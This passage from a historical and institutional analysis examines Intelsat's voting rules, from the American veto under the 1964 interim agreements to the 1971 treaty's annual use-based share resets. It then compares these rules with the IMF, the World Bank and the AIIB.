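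The United States insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Canada had shown interest early by joining Britain's request for talks in 1962. Japan's and Australia's aims are harder to establish because the American papers on the negotiations deal almost entirely with Europe. All three countries got the same terms as other investors: part-ownership of the satellites, a return on their capital, a chance to win contracts, and the right to use inventions that Intelsat paid for within the system for free. Each also had a large enough share for its own seat on the governing committee.

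### Comsat's two jobs

Comsat was a private company with public duties. Its ordinary shareholders elected six of its 15 directors, the telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected another six, and the president of the United States appointed three. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, where it held the American share of the capital and cast the American votes.

Comsat was also Intelsat's manager. The treaty, published in Britain as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), made Comsat responsible for designing, building and operating the satellites under policies set by a committee of the investors. Comsat drew up the budgets, recommended what type of satellite to build, and selected most contractors. It then voted in the committee on its own recommendations. *Statements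 of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) describes Comsat signing contracts on Intelsat's behalf, including the one for the fourth generation of satellites.

The partners had some protection, because Comsat needed other members' votes to get the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000 and for its own pay as manager. But the treaty named Comsat as manager and gave the committee no power to replace it. Richard Colino, who joined Comsat in March 1965 to coordinate its positions in the committee, says in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985) that his job covered both roles, manager and investor, which Comsat was then "throwing … hodgepodge together".

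Having a company represent the United States also meant that the company's board could refuse a deal. Colino recalls that in June 1964, after the negotiators had initialled the agreements, some of Comsat's directors wanted to delay approving them. The government flew directors in on National Guard planes for a quorum, and the chairman told the company's president that they should both resign if the board did not agree. Colino was not at the meeting and is repeating what he heard, but if his account is right, the American board came close to upsetting a bargain that gave America control, much as Congress later delayed an IMF reform that preserved the American veto.

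### Shares from a telephone forecast

Each investor's percentage, or "quota" in the interim agreements, determined both its votes and its share of the costs. At the $200 million total assumed in the agreements, Comsat's share was $122 million, Canada's $7.5 million and the Vatican's $100,000.

The negotiators set these percentages mainly by forecasting how much long-distance telephone traffic suited to satellites each country would have in 1968. Experts prepared the figures in Rome in 1963 and refined them in Montreal in April 1964, according to a US government paper for Intelsat's committee in October 1967. The forecast largely ignored television, data and any new demand satellites might create. According to Forethought, it did count domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

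The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. At talks in Geneva in June 1964, its delegates complained about American majority control based on telephone traffic with little regard for television, according to a telegram in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

The percentages did not change with actual use, and the American paper of 1967 predicted a substantial mismatch between the two by 1969. But members could gain share if costs exceeded $200 million. Nobody had to contribute more at that point, but if a member declined its part of the increase, the others could take it up, and votes were adjusted to match. Much as under the World Bank's pre-emptive rights, Comsat could keep its percentage by paying its part of any increase.

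### The floor under the American share

Other countries could join later, and the existing members' shares would fall in proportion to make room. But newcomers together could take no more than 17 percent of the total, so each founder would keep at least 83 percent of its original share.

| | Opening share | Share if newcomers take 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Europe, 15 signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
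| Canada | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 percent. This must be a slip, because 83 percent of that is 49.9, which is below the American minimum of 50.5 that Forethought itself gives. The annex to the Special Agreement, the companion text that the investors signed, lists 61.0 percent, as does the 1965 article *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*. Eighty-three percent of 61 is 50.63.

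Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so as long as Comsat held more than half the votes, it could pass them even if every other member voted no. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required the largest member's votes plus 8.5 points.

### The largest member plus 12.5

Comsat's majority was not enough for 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users, newcomers' shares and Comsat's pay. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat held 61 percent, so the threshold was 73.5 percent.

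The other members together held only 39 percent of the votes, so no proposal could reach 73.5 percent without Comsat. This gave the United States a veto, as its vote share does at the IMF, even though the treaty did not explicitly require the largest member's support.

Unlike the IMF's 85 percent, this threshold moved with the largest member's share. If newcomers reduced Comsat's share to 50.63 percent, the threshold would fall to 63.13 percent, and Comsat would still need 12.5 points from others. The other members could pass a decision without Comsat only if its share fell to 43.75 percent or less. At 43.75 percent, they would hold 56.25 percent, exactly the threshold (43.75 plus 12.5). The 17 percent limit on newcomers kept Comsat well above that point.

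Europe also had a veto if its members voted together. With a threshold of 73.5 percent, blocking a decision took more than 26.5 percent of the votes, and Europe had 30.5. Canada, Japan and Australia could add only 8.5 points to Comsat's votes, leaving it four points short of the threshold. Britain, France or Germany could make up the difference alone, as could Italy and Switzerland together. Comsat therefore needed the support of some European members, but not all of them.

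### What changed after 60 days

The Americans were in a hurry, and a European veto could have delayed them. The treaty therefore lowered the requirement from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days on the type of satellite, budget categories, large contracts or launches.

The threshold then fell to 69.5 percent, so a blocking minority needed more than 30.5 percent. Europe had exactly 30.5 percent and just missed having a veto. Comsat could outvote a united Europe only if Canada, Japan and Australia all joined it, because their combined 8.5 points were exactly what it needed. Britain could not take their place, because its 8.4 points would bring Comsat to only 69.4 percent.

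The Banzhaf index shows how much this changed. Suppose that Europe votes as a single bloc and the other four vote separately.

| Decision | Votes needed | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | more than 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Important | 73.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Four subjects, after 60 days | 69.5 | 9/19 | 7/19 | 1/19 |

On important decisions, Canada, Australia and Japan had no power as long as Europe stayed united. The 60-day rule gave them some power, most of it taken from Europe. If the Europeans split, the three countries' votes could matter from the first day.

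The lower requirement covered only the first satellites, planned for 1965, and the basic global system, planned for late 1967. The 12.5-point requirement always applied to decisions on later satellites, charges, new members' shares and Comsat's pay. So the treaty took away Europe's power to delay the start of the system but left its power over what came afterwards.

Enlargement could also weaken that power. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the total, they would have 12.5 points together with Canada, Japan and Australia, and Comsat could pass important decisions without any European support. The Europeans' one safeguard was that each newcomer's share needed the committee's approval under the 12.5-point rule, which they could refuse at the beginning. By the time of the conference on permanent terms, Intelsat had about 69 members, according to a COMSAT History Project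 interview.

### The promise to renegotiate

The treaty required the committee to report, within a year of the global system's start and no later than 1 January 1969, on what should replace the interim agreements. The US government then had three months to convene an international conference. The members were to aim for permanent arrangements that could take effect by 1 January 1970.

The report had to cover whether to keep the existing system or set up a permanent organisation with an international staff, which would have threatened Comsat's position as manager. It also had to represent "all shades of opinion". Without that requirement, Comsat could have written its own preferences into the report by simple majority, because the report was not among the 14 subjects that required extra votes. The permanent terms had to protect members' investments, remain open to every country in the International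 Telecommunication Union, and let all members help determine general policy.

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. In its paper for Rome, the State Department said that American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while only the United States had the rockets and the technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the eventual organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one. The Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position once they had satellites and rockets of their own.

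Fearon's commitment problem arises because a rising party cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later. At Intelsat, the promise came from the declining party, the United States, which agreed to reopen terms that favoured it. It could accept this because some of what it wanted would be settled by then. The most important early choice was between many medium-altitude satellites and a few geostationary ones, which stay above one point on the equator. Three geostationary satellites can cover nearly the whole world. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about this choice and much less about influence afterwards. The American papers support the first claim better than the second. They show officials trying to use their advantage while it lasted, but not that those officials were indifferent to what followed.

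The promise guaranteed a conference but not an agreement, which was a weakness for Europe. The interim terms would remain in force until permanent ones replaced them, so a deadlock would favour the United States. A dissatisfied member could leave on three months' notice, but in 1964 it had no other system to join. The promise would be more useful to Europe if its technology improved before the conference, because a threat to leave would then be credible. The permanent terms took effect only in 1973, three years later than planned.

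### If most decisions were unanimous

The treaty required the committee to try for unanimity before voting, and Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous. As with consensus at the IMF, this unanimity does not show that the vetoes were unimportant.

As manager, Comsat prepared most proposals and could adjust them before a meeting if it expected the Europeans to block them. On ordinary matters, its partners might have voted yes because they would have lost anyway. Colino remembered Comsat as having an "absolute veto on all decisions", which suggests that its staff knew the rules well even when nobody invoked them.

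A dispute from before the committee existed suggests how partners without a vote could influence a plan by threatening not to join. In early 1964 Comsat and the Pentagon wanted the new satellites to carry American military traffic as well as commercial calls. Sweden and Austria, which would have had less than 1 percent of the votes between them, reportedly said that they could not join a system if half of it was reserved for the American military. Chet Holifield, a congressman investigating the plan, warned President Johnson that the State Department would not approve it if the foreign partners objected, and a White House adviser feared that the plan would drive other countries away. Many American experts also disliked it on technical grounds, and the armed forces eventually built their own satellites.

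## Intelsat's renegotiation and its moving vote weights

The conference that the United States had promised in 1964 opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The head of the American delegation hoped to finish in a single meeting, and President Nixon expected an agreement by the end of the year. Abbott Washburn, who took over the delegation that December, says in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the talks lasted 27 months. Under the resulting treaty, the United States lost its veto, and each member's investment share was reset every year to match its use of the satellites.

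### What the delegations wanted

The American delegates wanted Comsat to keep managing the satellites while members worked towards an international manager. They proposed a governing body of about 18 members with weighted votes, much like the existing committee, and a weak annual assembly of all members. But most of Intelsat's members had joined after 1964, and many of them wanted an international organisation rather than one run by an American company.

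The papers in INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee II* (1969) record a dispute over Intelsat's legal form that was partly about Comsat. Intelsat was a joint venture and could not own property or sign contracts in its own name. The American delegates saw no need to change this, because Comsat could sign for everyone. They added that suppliers would rather have a direct claim on the members, and that Comsat might lose tax deductions if Intelsat became a separate legal body. The Swiss replied that members could enforce their rights against suppliers only through Comsat, so sovereign governments depended in practice on a private company under another country's law. They wanted a body like the World Bank, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The 1971 treaty gave Intelsat all three powers.

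Most delegations accepted that each member's investment should match its use of the system, because the telephone forecasts behind the 1964 percentages no longer matched the traffic. Kuwait's delegates objected that fewer than ten countries would then hold more than two-thirds of the shares and govern Intelsat's policies. They proposed dividing 40 percent of the shares equally and the other 60 percent by use. With 65 members, the equal portion would give each about 0.62 percent. The table applies their plan to a traffic forecast for 1970 that left out domestic calls.

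| | Share by use alone | Share under Kuwait's plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.6 | 19.6 |
| Britain | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Japan | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| India | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Kuwait | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ten largest users Kuwait listed had 65.7 percent between them, slightly less than it claimed. Counting domestic traffic would have raised the American share and could easily have made the claim true. Any member with less than about 1.5 percent of the use, including Kuwait, would have gained under Kuwait's plan.

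Canada wanted to leave domestic traffic out. Its delegate recalled that if all domestic traffic had counted in 1964, the United States and Canada would have been entitled to about 99 percent of the investment. Australia objected to any automatic link between use and shares. It thought no member's share should change merely because traffic had grown elsewhere, and it pointed out that many members would need their government's approval to invest more. Australia and New Zealand preferred to reset shares every three years.

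### The compromise of 1970

The first session ended on 21 March 1969 without an agreement. A preparatory committee met three times that year to reduce the number of rival proposals, and the full conference resumed in February 1970. By the spring Intelsat had 74 members, as COMSAT (1970) reported when Yugoslavia became the first East European country to join.

In 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a package covering several of the disputes. The two countries, once America's counterweight to Europe, now mediated between the Americans and everyone else. Washburn dates their package to May, while Forethought places it in the session that ended on 20 March. The conference accepted it as the basis for a treaty, and a working group spent the rest of the year drafting the text. The final session began on 14 April 1971, and a smaller package settled the remaining points in May.

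The Americans could have held out, because the 1964 terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. Looking back 14 years later, Washburn said Comsat was willing to compromise because it expected other countries' use to grow faster than America's, so its share would fall anyway. Still, Comsat's chairman at the time seemed to him to take the outcome almost as a personal defeat. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that Comsat's signature was in doubt until the end, but Washburn remembered no serious doubt.

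### Regional satellites and American rockets

At the conference, the United States wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted to be free to launch their own satellites. Washburn remembered France as the most difficult delegation throughout. The compromise was Article XIV of the treaty, under which a member planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first. The assembly of member governments would then judge whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's, whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm, and whether it would hinder direct links between members. The delegates argued for a long time about penalties for ignoring the assembly's findings, and finally agreed that the findings would only be recommendations.

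The United States also had influence through its ability to grant or refuse launches, because Europe was still developing a rocket that could launch communications satellites. American officials worried that launching a domestic Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat would set a precedent and make it hard to refuse Europe the same help.

They also wanted European money for the American space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. In October 1970 Alexis Johnson told the European Space Conference, a group of governments planning joint space projects, that the United States was prepared to launch their regional satellites unless Intelsat found against them, regardless of how the United States had voted. The offer depended on substantial European participation in the new programme.

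Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, objected that December. Johnson's reply in January 1971, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, narrowed the offer. He wrote that he would promise a launch only if two-thirds of the assembly voted in favour, and that any proposal with less support would count as rejected. If 40 of the 79 governments that were members at the end of the talks supported a satellite and 39 opposed it, neither side would have two-thirds. Europe could have argued under the October offer that there was no finding against the satellite and the United States had to launch it, but the January version left the United States free to refuse.

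Johnson took the new wording from Comsat, with slight revisions. He wrote that there was only the remotest chance that two-thirds of the assembly would support a system that the United States said would seriously harm Intelsat. The United States would have only one vote in the assembly, so he was relying on its influence over other governments. The final text of Article XIV does not cover the case where neither side has two-thirds.

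### Who voted on what

Each government that signed the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) either invested in Intelsat itself or named a telecommunications company or agency to do so. These investors were the treaty's Signatories, and Comsat remained the American one.

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Majority on matters of substance |
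|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Meeting of Signatories | Investors | One each | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Board of Governors | Large investors and groups of smaller ones | By use, up to 40 percent | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |

A staff under a director general carried out the Board's decisions and had no vote. Forethought describes votes in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but the treaty gave each investor one vote.

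The Assembly was officially the principal body, but it met only every two years and could do little more than recommend on general policy, though it decided on amendments and confirmed the director general. The Meeting of Signatories set general rules for charges and for sharing out satellite capacity. It also controlled the ceiling on Intelsat's capital, initially $500 million, so small investors had an equal vote on how much the large ones might have to contribute. The Board could exceed the ceiling by 10 percent.

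The Board adopted budgets, approved contracts and planned the satellites. An investor needed a minimum share for a seat of its own, and the Meeting of Signatories reset this minimum each year to keep the number of governors at about 20. Smaller investors could reach the minimum by combining their shares. Any five investors from the same region could also claim a seat together, however little they owned, up to a limit of two such seats per region and five overall. These rules responded to Kuwait's complaint about domination by a few large users. They let small investors gain seats by pooling their shares or forming regional groups, but did not make shares equal.

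The treaty also dealt with Canada's complaint about domestic traffic. All use counted towards a member's investment share, but ordinary domestic use did not count towards its votes on the Board, so calls between New York and Los Angeles could increase Comsat's investment share without giving it more votes. Calls between California and Hawaii counted towards both because they crossed the high seas.

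### Could a member with 40 percent block alone?

No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the Board's votes. The other governors split any excess equally. If one governor was entitled to 52 percent and there were 24 others, each of the 24 received an extra half a percentage point. This increased the vote of a governor with 1 percent by half, but that of a governor with 10 percent by only a twentieth.

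The cap alone would not have ended the veto. A weighted decision needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could still block it. The cap would have had to be 33⅓ percent or lower to prevent this. The American veto on the Board disappeared because the governors could also pass a decision if all but three of them agreed, regardless of their combined share of the votes.

Suppose that the Board has 25 governors. One, A, has 40 percent of the votes, and the other 24 have 2.5 percent each.

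| | Support needed among the other 24 |
|---|---|
| To pass a proposal that A supports | 11 |
| To pass a proposal that A opposes, by weighted votes | Impossible |
| To pass a proposal that A opposes, by headcount | 22 |

A could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors also refused to support it. Unlike Comsat, which could once pass ordinary matters alone, A could not pass any substantive decision by itself, because each one needed at least four governors.

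The cap made more difference to what A could pass. Without it, A would have 52 percent and the others 2 percent each, and A would need eight of them to reach two-thirds. The cap raised that number to 11.

A large member could not stop the Board from meeting by staying away either, as Comsat could have done in the old committee. A meeting could go ahead if no more than three governors were absent, however many votes those three held.

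It is less clear how often the cap applied. Washburn recalled that the United States had more than half of both the ownership and the use during the talks, which would put it well above the 40 percent cap. But the forecast Kuwait used, which left out domestic traffic, already put the American share of use below a third.

Amendments followed the same pattern as Board decisions. After two-thirds of the Assembly had approved an amendment, it took effect once it was ratified either by two-thirds of the member states with two-thirds of the investment, or by 85 percent of the states, whatever they had invested. Unlike the IMF's 85 percent, this was a share of member countries, not votes, so it removed the American veto. With 79 members, it would have taken 12 states to stop an amendment that all the others had ratified. An amendment bound members that had not accepted it, unless they left.

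The treaty needed ratification by two-thirds of the existing member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the shares under the 1964 terms. Comsat still had more than half of those shares, so the United States kept a veto over the start of this system. Nixon's *Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications* (1972) announced in December that enough members had ratified, and the treaty took effect on 12 February 1973. If it had not taken effect within another eight days, its 18-month deadline would have passed and the 1964 terms would have continued.

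### The end of Comsat's management

The treaty replaced Comsat as manager in stages over six years. Comsat first got a contract to keep running the satellites. A secretary general took over finance and administration. He could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company.

Meanwhile the Board had to study permanent arrangements, using reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. It had four years to make recommendations, and the Assembly had one more year to adopt a structure. A director general was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ran out in February 1979.

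After that, the director general was to contract out technical work as far as practicable. Washburn presents this as a continuing role for Comsat, but the treaty refers only to "one or more competent entities", which could be of various nationalities, so Comsat had no guarantee of the work. The United States could not prolong the contract by withholding its votes, because the treaty fixed the end date and only an amendment could change it.

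### How use became votes

The rules for resetting shares turned use into votes in several steps. They are in the Operating Agreement, the investors' companion text to the treaty, and both texts appear in *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

1. Intelsat added up the charges that each investor owed for using the satellites over the previous six months and divided them by the number of days they covered. It ignored anyone with fewer than 90 days of charges.
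2. On 1 March each year, each investor's new share became its percentage of everyone's use measured in this way. No share could be lower than 0.05 percent, even for a member that did not use the satellites at all.
3. Intelsat worked out the value of the investors' stake, mainly the original cost of its assets minus depreciation and debts.
4. Investors whose shares had grown paid for the increase at this valuation, and those whose shares had shrunk received the money.
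5. The new shares determined votes and seats on the Board from the next annual Meeting of Signatories.

Intelsat also recalculated shares when a member joined or left. It measured use by charges, so it did not have to compare a television broadcast with a telephone call. Malaysia and New Zealand had both suggested this method in 1969.

The four-member body from the first section shows how this worked. In one half-year, A pays $40 million in charges, B $30 million, C $20 million and D $10 million, so their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A year later, D's charges have risen to $35 million and nobody else's have changed. Suppose the investors' stake is worth $500 million.

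| | Charges | Old share | New share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | 40% | 32% | Receives $40 million |
| B | $30 million | 30% | 24% | Receives $30 million |
| C | $20 million | 20% | 16% | Receives $20 million |
| D | $35 million | 10% | 28% | Pays $90 million |

D's share almost triples without a vote. A, B and C use the satellites as much as before but still lose shares. Australia had objected to this. In return, they get back part of their capital and have to contribute less in future.

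The final rules met another of Australia's objections. If D's government did not want to pay $90 million, D could ask to keep its old share, provided that other investors were willing to take up the difference. They would divide it in proportion to their previous shares, so if A, B and C all agreed, everyone would return to their old share. This arrangement lasted only until the next annual reset. D could decline the extra votes, but the other three could not stop D from taking them without amending the agreement.

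Amending the Operating Agreement required a two-thirds vote in the Meeting of Signatories, then approval by either two-thirds of the investors, together holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of the investors, regardless of their shares. A large investor whose share was falling could neither change the formula alone nor block a change that nearly all the others wanted.

Shares also earned a return, so a government that cared little about votes could still have a financial reason to take its full share. By the early 1990s, Intelsat set its charges to earn members 16 to 18 percent before tax on capital that other users relied on, according to Comsat's *Form 10-K* (1994).

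### Comsat's falling share

The American share had fallen by about two-thirds from its 1964 level by the early 1990s, but it was still the largest.

| Date | American investment share |
|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0 |
| During the talks of 1969 to 1971 | more than 50 |
| March 1992 | 21.9 |
| March 1993 | 21.8 |
| March 1994 | 20.2 |

These figures do not show when the United States' share fell below a third, after which it could no longer block even a weighted majority alone. If its voting share equaled its investment share in 1994, it would have needed partners with just over 13 percent of the votes to block a weighted majority that year. It would also have needed three other governors to prevent a decision by headcount.

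Comsat's share dropped from 21.8 to 20.2 percent in March 1994. If the valuation was close to the owners' equity in Intelsat at the end of 1993, about $1,687 million, Comsat would have received about $27 million for the 1.6 points. It would also have had to cover less of Intelsat's outstanding contracts, which came to about $1,725 million.

Washburn said in 1985 that American use of Intelsat had kept growing, but more slowly than everyone else's, so the American share fell. Membership had reached 110 countries by then and was still rising, and each country that built a ground station could add to the total traffic against which Intelsat measured that share.

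### Rivals, cables and privatization

Undersea telephone cables competed with Intelsat for international calls from the start. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East followed in the 1980s. The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed small.

The United States had argued for a single system in 1969, but in the 1980s it began to license competitors. President Reagan's *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (1984) cleared the way for separate international systems, and the following year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, approved several private ones. The consultation procedure in Article XIV still applied, but the Europeans had insisted that it produce only recommendations, which now helped the United States. It could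 go ahead with an American system and remain a member even if the Assembly found that the system would seriously harm Intelsat.

At the request of the State and Commerce departments, which wanted to protect Intelsat, the FCC barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network. Their operators could sell private networks to companies such as banks but could not carry ordinary calls. Washburn, who had served on the FCC until 1982, compared this restriction to a safety net made of cheesecloth. He predicted that companies that had spent millions on satellites would later ask the government to lift it, as had happened with the long-distance telephone company MCI. By 1994, Comsat reported that the government was phasing the restrictions out.

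Intelsat relaxed its own procedure too. From November 1992 it presumed that a separate system did no significant economic harm if that system carried only private traffic, or no more than 1,250 public telephone circuits on each satellite. Intelsat planned to drop the economic harm test between 1996 and 1998.

Washburn thought that fibre-optic cables would be a greater challenge than rival satellites, because the cables could carry television as well as telephone calls and did not face the same restrictions. Comsat's three largest customers, AT&T, MCI and Sprint, part-owned undersea cables and could move traffic to them from Intelsat's satellites. In 1993 Comsat signed new contracts that cut its rates for all three. Forethought reports that Intelsat lost most telephone traffic between fixed points to fibre in the 1990s and turned to other services, especially in regions without cables.

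Cables also weakened the case for Intelsat as an international body. Its treaty required it to charge all members the same rate for each type of use, so when competition on busy routes forced prices down, poor countries paid less too. Forethought argues that rich countries lost interest in supporting this arrangement. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of America's original reason for courting developing countries. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

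### Did moving weights keep members in?

Moving vote weights may have helped hold Intelsat together. A country whose traffic grew received more votes on the next annual schedule, without having to ask or threaten to leave. Intelsat grew from 79 members in 1971 to 131 by 1994, even though members could leave on three months' notice and get their capital back over time. Washburn said in 1985 that nobody had asked to amend the agreements.

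The number of members is weak evidence for this, however. A country could join for 0.05 percent of the investment and remain a member while sending most of its traffic elsewhere. Many countries probably joined simply because Intelsat offered the best international links they could get. Countries could use the satellites without joining, as the Soviet Union did, but members also earned a return on their capital, which gave them another reason to join that had nothing to do with votes. The absence of amendments is better evidence, since it suggests that members were not fighting over shares. But the new rules had been in force for only 12 years when Washburn spoke, and he had helped to negotiate them.

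A less favourable reading is that the United States became readier to support rivals as its influence in Intelsat declined. The timing is consistent with this, since the United States opposed separate systems in 1969, when its share was above half, and was approving them by 1985. Its financial stake had also shrunk. For every dollar that competition took off Intelsat's value, Comsat would have borne more than 50 cents under the 1964 terms, but only about 20 cents in 1994.

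The contemporary evidence suggests a motive other than lost votes. Washburn opposed the new policy and had testified on it before Congress about five times, so he had every reason to look for a discreditable explanation. Yet he attributed the policy to the Reagan administration's belief that competition of any kind must be good, and did not mention lost votes. If resentment at lost influence had driven the policy, the State and Commerce departments would probably not have insisted on restrictions to protect Intelsat. The Europeans had wanted their own satellites while the United States was still dominant, and the telephone companies would have laid fibre cables whoever controlled the Board.

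Weights based on use may still have made the drift towards rivals easier. If a member with 25 percent of all use moves two-fifths of its traffic to a competitor, its use falls from 25 units to 15 and the total falls from 100 to 90. Its share drops to 16.7 percent at the next reset, and the other members have to buy the 8.3-point difference from it. The member then has fewer votes to defend Intelsat with and less money at risk if Intelsat declines, so it has less reason to keep the rest of its traffic there.

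## Why votes followed power in one body and lagged in the others

Intelsat reset its members' votes every year according to their use of the satellites. The IMF and the World Bank change votes only when members agree, and in both, China's share of the vote is about a third of its share of world output. The table compares the three sets of rules, with Intelsat's as they were after 1973.

| | IMF | World Bank (IBRD) | Intelsat |
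|---|---|---|---|
| What sets a member's weight | Its quota, which members negotiate with a formula as a guide | Its shares, which members negotiate in the same way | Its part of all charges for use over six months |
| Who must agree to a change | Members with 85 percent of the votes, and each member whose quota changes | Members with 75 percent of the votes; each can then buy enough shares to keep its percentage | Nobody, unless members want to change the method |
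| How often weights come up for review | At least every five years | Every five years | Every year |
| Highest threshold (for amendments) | 85 percent of the votes and three-fifths of the members; everyone for a few provisions | The same | Two-thirds of the members with two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of the members |
| Must national legislatures act? | Often, and the US Congress can hold up everyone's increase | Often, to pay for shares, but other members need not wait | Not for the reset, though some members needed approval to invest more |
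| How a member leaves | By written notice, at once | By written notice, at once | On three months' notice |

The rules of the IMF and the Bank make leaving easier than Intelsat's did, but a country that leaves the IMF gives up its claim to emergency loans. Under the Bank's Articles, it also loses its Bank membership three months later, unless members with three-quarters of the votes let it stay.

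### Automatic and negotiated changes

The simplest explanation for the difference is that Intelsat's members didn't have to vote for shares to change. A member about to lose share needed a large majority to stop the change, whereas an IMF member that wants to gain share needs 85 percent of the votes to approve it.

A formula alone does not make votes follow power. The IMF and the Bank both have formulas that give new results whenever the data change, but their members can leave every share unchanged, as they did in the Bank's last two reviews. Votes followed power in Intelsat because it applied the formula's results without asking members to approve them.

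Intelsat's method of basing votes on use would not have suited the IMF, whose heaviest users are its borrowers. Intelsat's heaviest users were also its main source of income, so it made sense to give them the most votes and the largest share of the investment. At the IMF, votes based on use would put debtors in charge of the lenders' money. On two matters, the IMF's Articles instead take votes away from countries that borrow.

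An automatic formula based on output would avoid that problem, but a larger quota obliges a government to pay more in, and few parliaments would let a formula commit them to sums they had not approved. The pending increase in the American quota is about $56 billion, while the owners' entire equity in Intelsat was under $1.7 billion in 1993. Intelsat's American investor was also a private company, so it did not need a vote in Congress each time its share changed.

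The automatic rule explains how votes moved after 1973. It doesn't explain why the United States agreed to the rule in 1971.

### Competition between institutions

Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist, argues that a body's willingness to redistribute votes depends on how easily its members can do without it. He set out the theory in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) and developed it in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017). The theory borrows from the economics of competition between firms, in which a company with many competitors has to please its customers. A dissatisfied member can likewise credibly threaten to leave a body if other bodies, single governments or private firms offer something similar, and the body then has to adjust or decline. Where members have no alternative, a body can keep an unfair distribution of votes for decades and remain important.

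Lipscy puts development aid in the competitive group because donors of any size can give it, alone or together. Crisis lending is less open to competition. In the Stanford News Service interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, he said that a rival to the IMF would need enough money, access to sensitive information, and a membership broad enough to give political cover. Broad membership matters because crisis loans come with unpopular conditions, which a government can accept more easily from a body that includes most of the world than from a single foreign power.

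His main evidence is Japan, which in 1980 ranked fifth in IMF votes although it had the world's second-largest economy. Japanese officials then campaigned at both the IMF and the World Bank for more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for Japan's ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money if their demands were not met. Lipscy finds that Japan achieved its aims much faster at the Bank. On votes alone, the gap was a matter of years. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in the 1980s, and IMF members agreed to a comparable rise only in the early 1990s.

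Comparing the IMF and the World Bank is attractive because the same countries belong to both. The 2015 article overstates the similarity when it says that their internal rules are identical too, because the Bank needs fewer votes to issue shares than the IMF needs to change quotas. In the 1980s the United States could block a quota increase for Japan at the IMF, but with about a fifth of the Bank's votes it could not block an issue of shares for Japan there without help. The difference in thresholds therefore predicts the same result as the difference in competition.

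Threats to leave do not always work quickly. The United States told UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, that the countries paying most of its budget should have more say, and left in the mid-1980s when other members refused. By Lipscy's account, serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly 20 years. But at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the United States won better voting rules by threatening to withdraw its funding.

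Intelsat, another of Lipscy's cases, fits a simple version of the theory poorly because its voting rules changed before it faced substantial private competition. Members agreed to the new rules in 1971, but according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown*, that competition arrived only by the late 1980s. In 1971 a dissatisfied member could leave but had no comparable system to join. A defender of the theory could answer that the threat was already visible, since the Europeans were planning their own satellites and American officials were trying to use their control of rockets to manage them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always find a competitor that somebody expected.

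The theory fits Intelsat's later history better. By the 1980s Intelsat was adjusting its votes every year, as the theory predicts for a body under competitive pressure, but it still lost business to cables and private satellites. Adjusting votes can satisfy a member that wants more influence, but it did nothing to stop these competitors, whose owners wanted Intelsat's customers rather than more votes.

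### China's own blocking share

If aid is the competitive field, China should have been able to use a new development bank as leverage. It led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and an authorised capital of $100 billion. The United States did not join. According to the Congressional Research Service, observers widely see China's dissatisfaction with its votes in other institutions as one reason for founding the bank.

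The AIIB's voting rules resemble the World Bank's. Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*, explains that the founders adapted existing models so that the bank could start quickly and investors could assess it easily. (She was its first general counsel.) The treaty, which Britain published as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), gives each member three kinds of votes:

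- one vote for each share it holds;
- an equal portion of the basic votes, which make up 12 percent of the total;
- 600 extra votes if it was a founder.

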